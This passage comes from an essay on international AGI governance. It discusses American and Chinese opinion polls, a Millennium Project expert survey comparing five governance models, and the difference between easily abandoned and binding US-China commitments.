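Pollsters have asked less about joint development. When Gallup asked Americans how their country should advance its AI, about four in ten wanted it to work with a broad coalition of allies and friendly countries, and about one in seven wanted it to work alone. This is encouraging for an allied project like MacAskill's or Belfield's, but it doesn't show whether Americans would support one that includes China.

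There is much less evidence about Chinese opinion. In a 2024 Ipsos poll, 83% of Chinese respondents said that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Ipsos warns that its Chinese sample is more urban, educated and well-off than the population. In 2023 a Beijing research centre asked several hundred people in China about the proposed six-month pause. Roughly a quarter supported it, but about nine in ten wanted safety rules for large models that serve the public. The sample wasn't random, and people in China may be careful about what they tell a pollster.

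### What experts think would work

In late 2023 a network of futures researchers asked specialists to judge five ways of governing AGI. The Millennium Project's *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) gives the share who rated each one's effectiveness "high" or "very high":

| Model | Share |
|---|---|
| A body of governments, companies and others, supported by specialised AI systems | 51% |
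| A UN agency for AGI that shares tasks with existing UN and trade bodies | 47% |
| A decentralised AGI that nobody owns | 45% |
| The most powerful chips in a few internationally supervised centres, with equal access for treaty members | 42% |
| A UN agency with separate divisions for AGI and narrower AI | 41% |

About 230 people answered at least one question. The Millennium Project found them through its own contacts, so they don't represent experts in general. Even with a random sample of that size, most of the differences in the table would be too small to mean much.

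The third and fourth rows describe nearly opposite models. The decentralised one resembles Goertzel's SingularityNET, the example given in the question, while the other would put the most important hardware under international supervision. They received nearly the same support, and neither persuaded a majority, so experts who agree that AGI needs global governance can still disagree about something as basic as whether it should be centralised.

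Participants agreed more about aims than about methods. On a ten-point scale, 70% gave a nine or ten to the ability to switch off an AGI that breaks its rules. Only 29% gave a nine or ten to continuous monitoring through software built into every AGI. One participant objected that such software would do little to stop people who ignored the law. Another thought trade blocs and military alliances had far more leverage over research than individual countries did, which fits what the EU has achieved since.

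### Cheap promises and costly ones

Governments have mostly accepted cooperation that they can easily abandon. They can leave a dialogue, ignore a scientific report or fail to report an incident without falling behind in the competition to build better AI. So far, the United States and China have not agreed to cap training runs, admit foreign inspectors to data centres or move frontier development into a shared laboratory, which are the measures that advocates of limits and joint projects need.

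The Montreal Protocol also began modestly, but its first version had a baseline, a formula and a required cut, which members later voted to make larger. The US-Chinese arrangements don't yet contain a number that the two countries could tighten. An agreed threshold for reporting incidents might become the first, and it would require very little of either country.

These measures also do little to direct AGI toward disease, poverty or climate change. The Seoul promises and the EU's law may discourage companies from building some dangerous capabilities, but they don't encourage anyone to build useful ones. The UN dialogue and the New Delhi declaration are about sharing the benefits, and the companies with the best models are free to ignore both. WAICO is a partial exception, because China's government has influence over companies that make some of the strongest open models. The government could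 ask them to build what poorer members need, and whether it pays them will matter more than the wording of WAICO's founding agreement.
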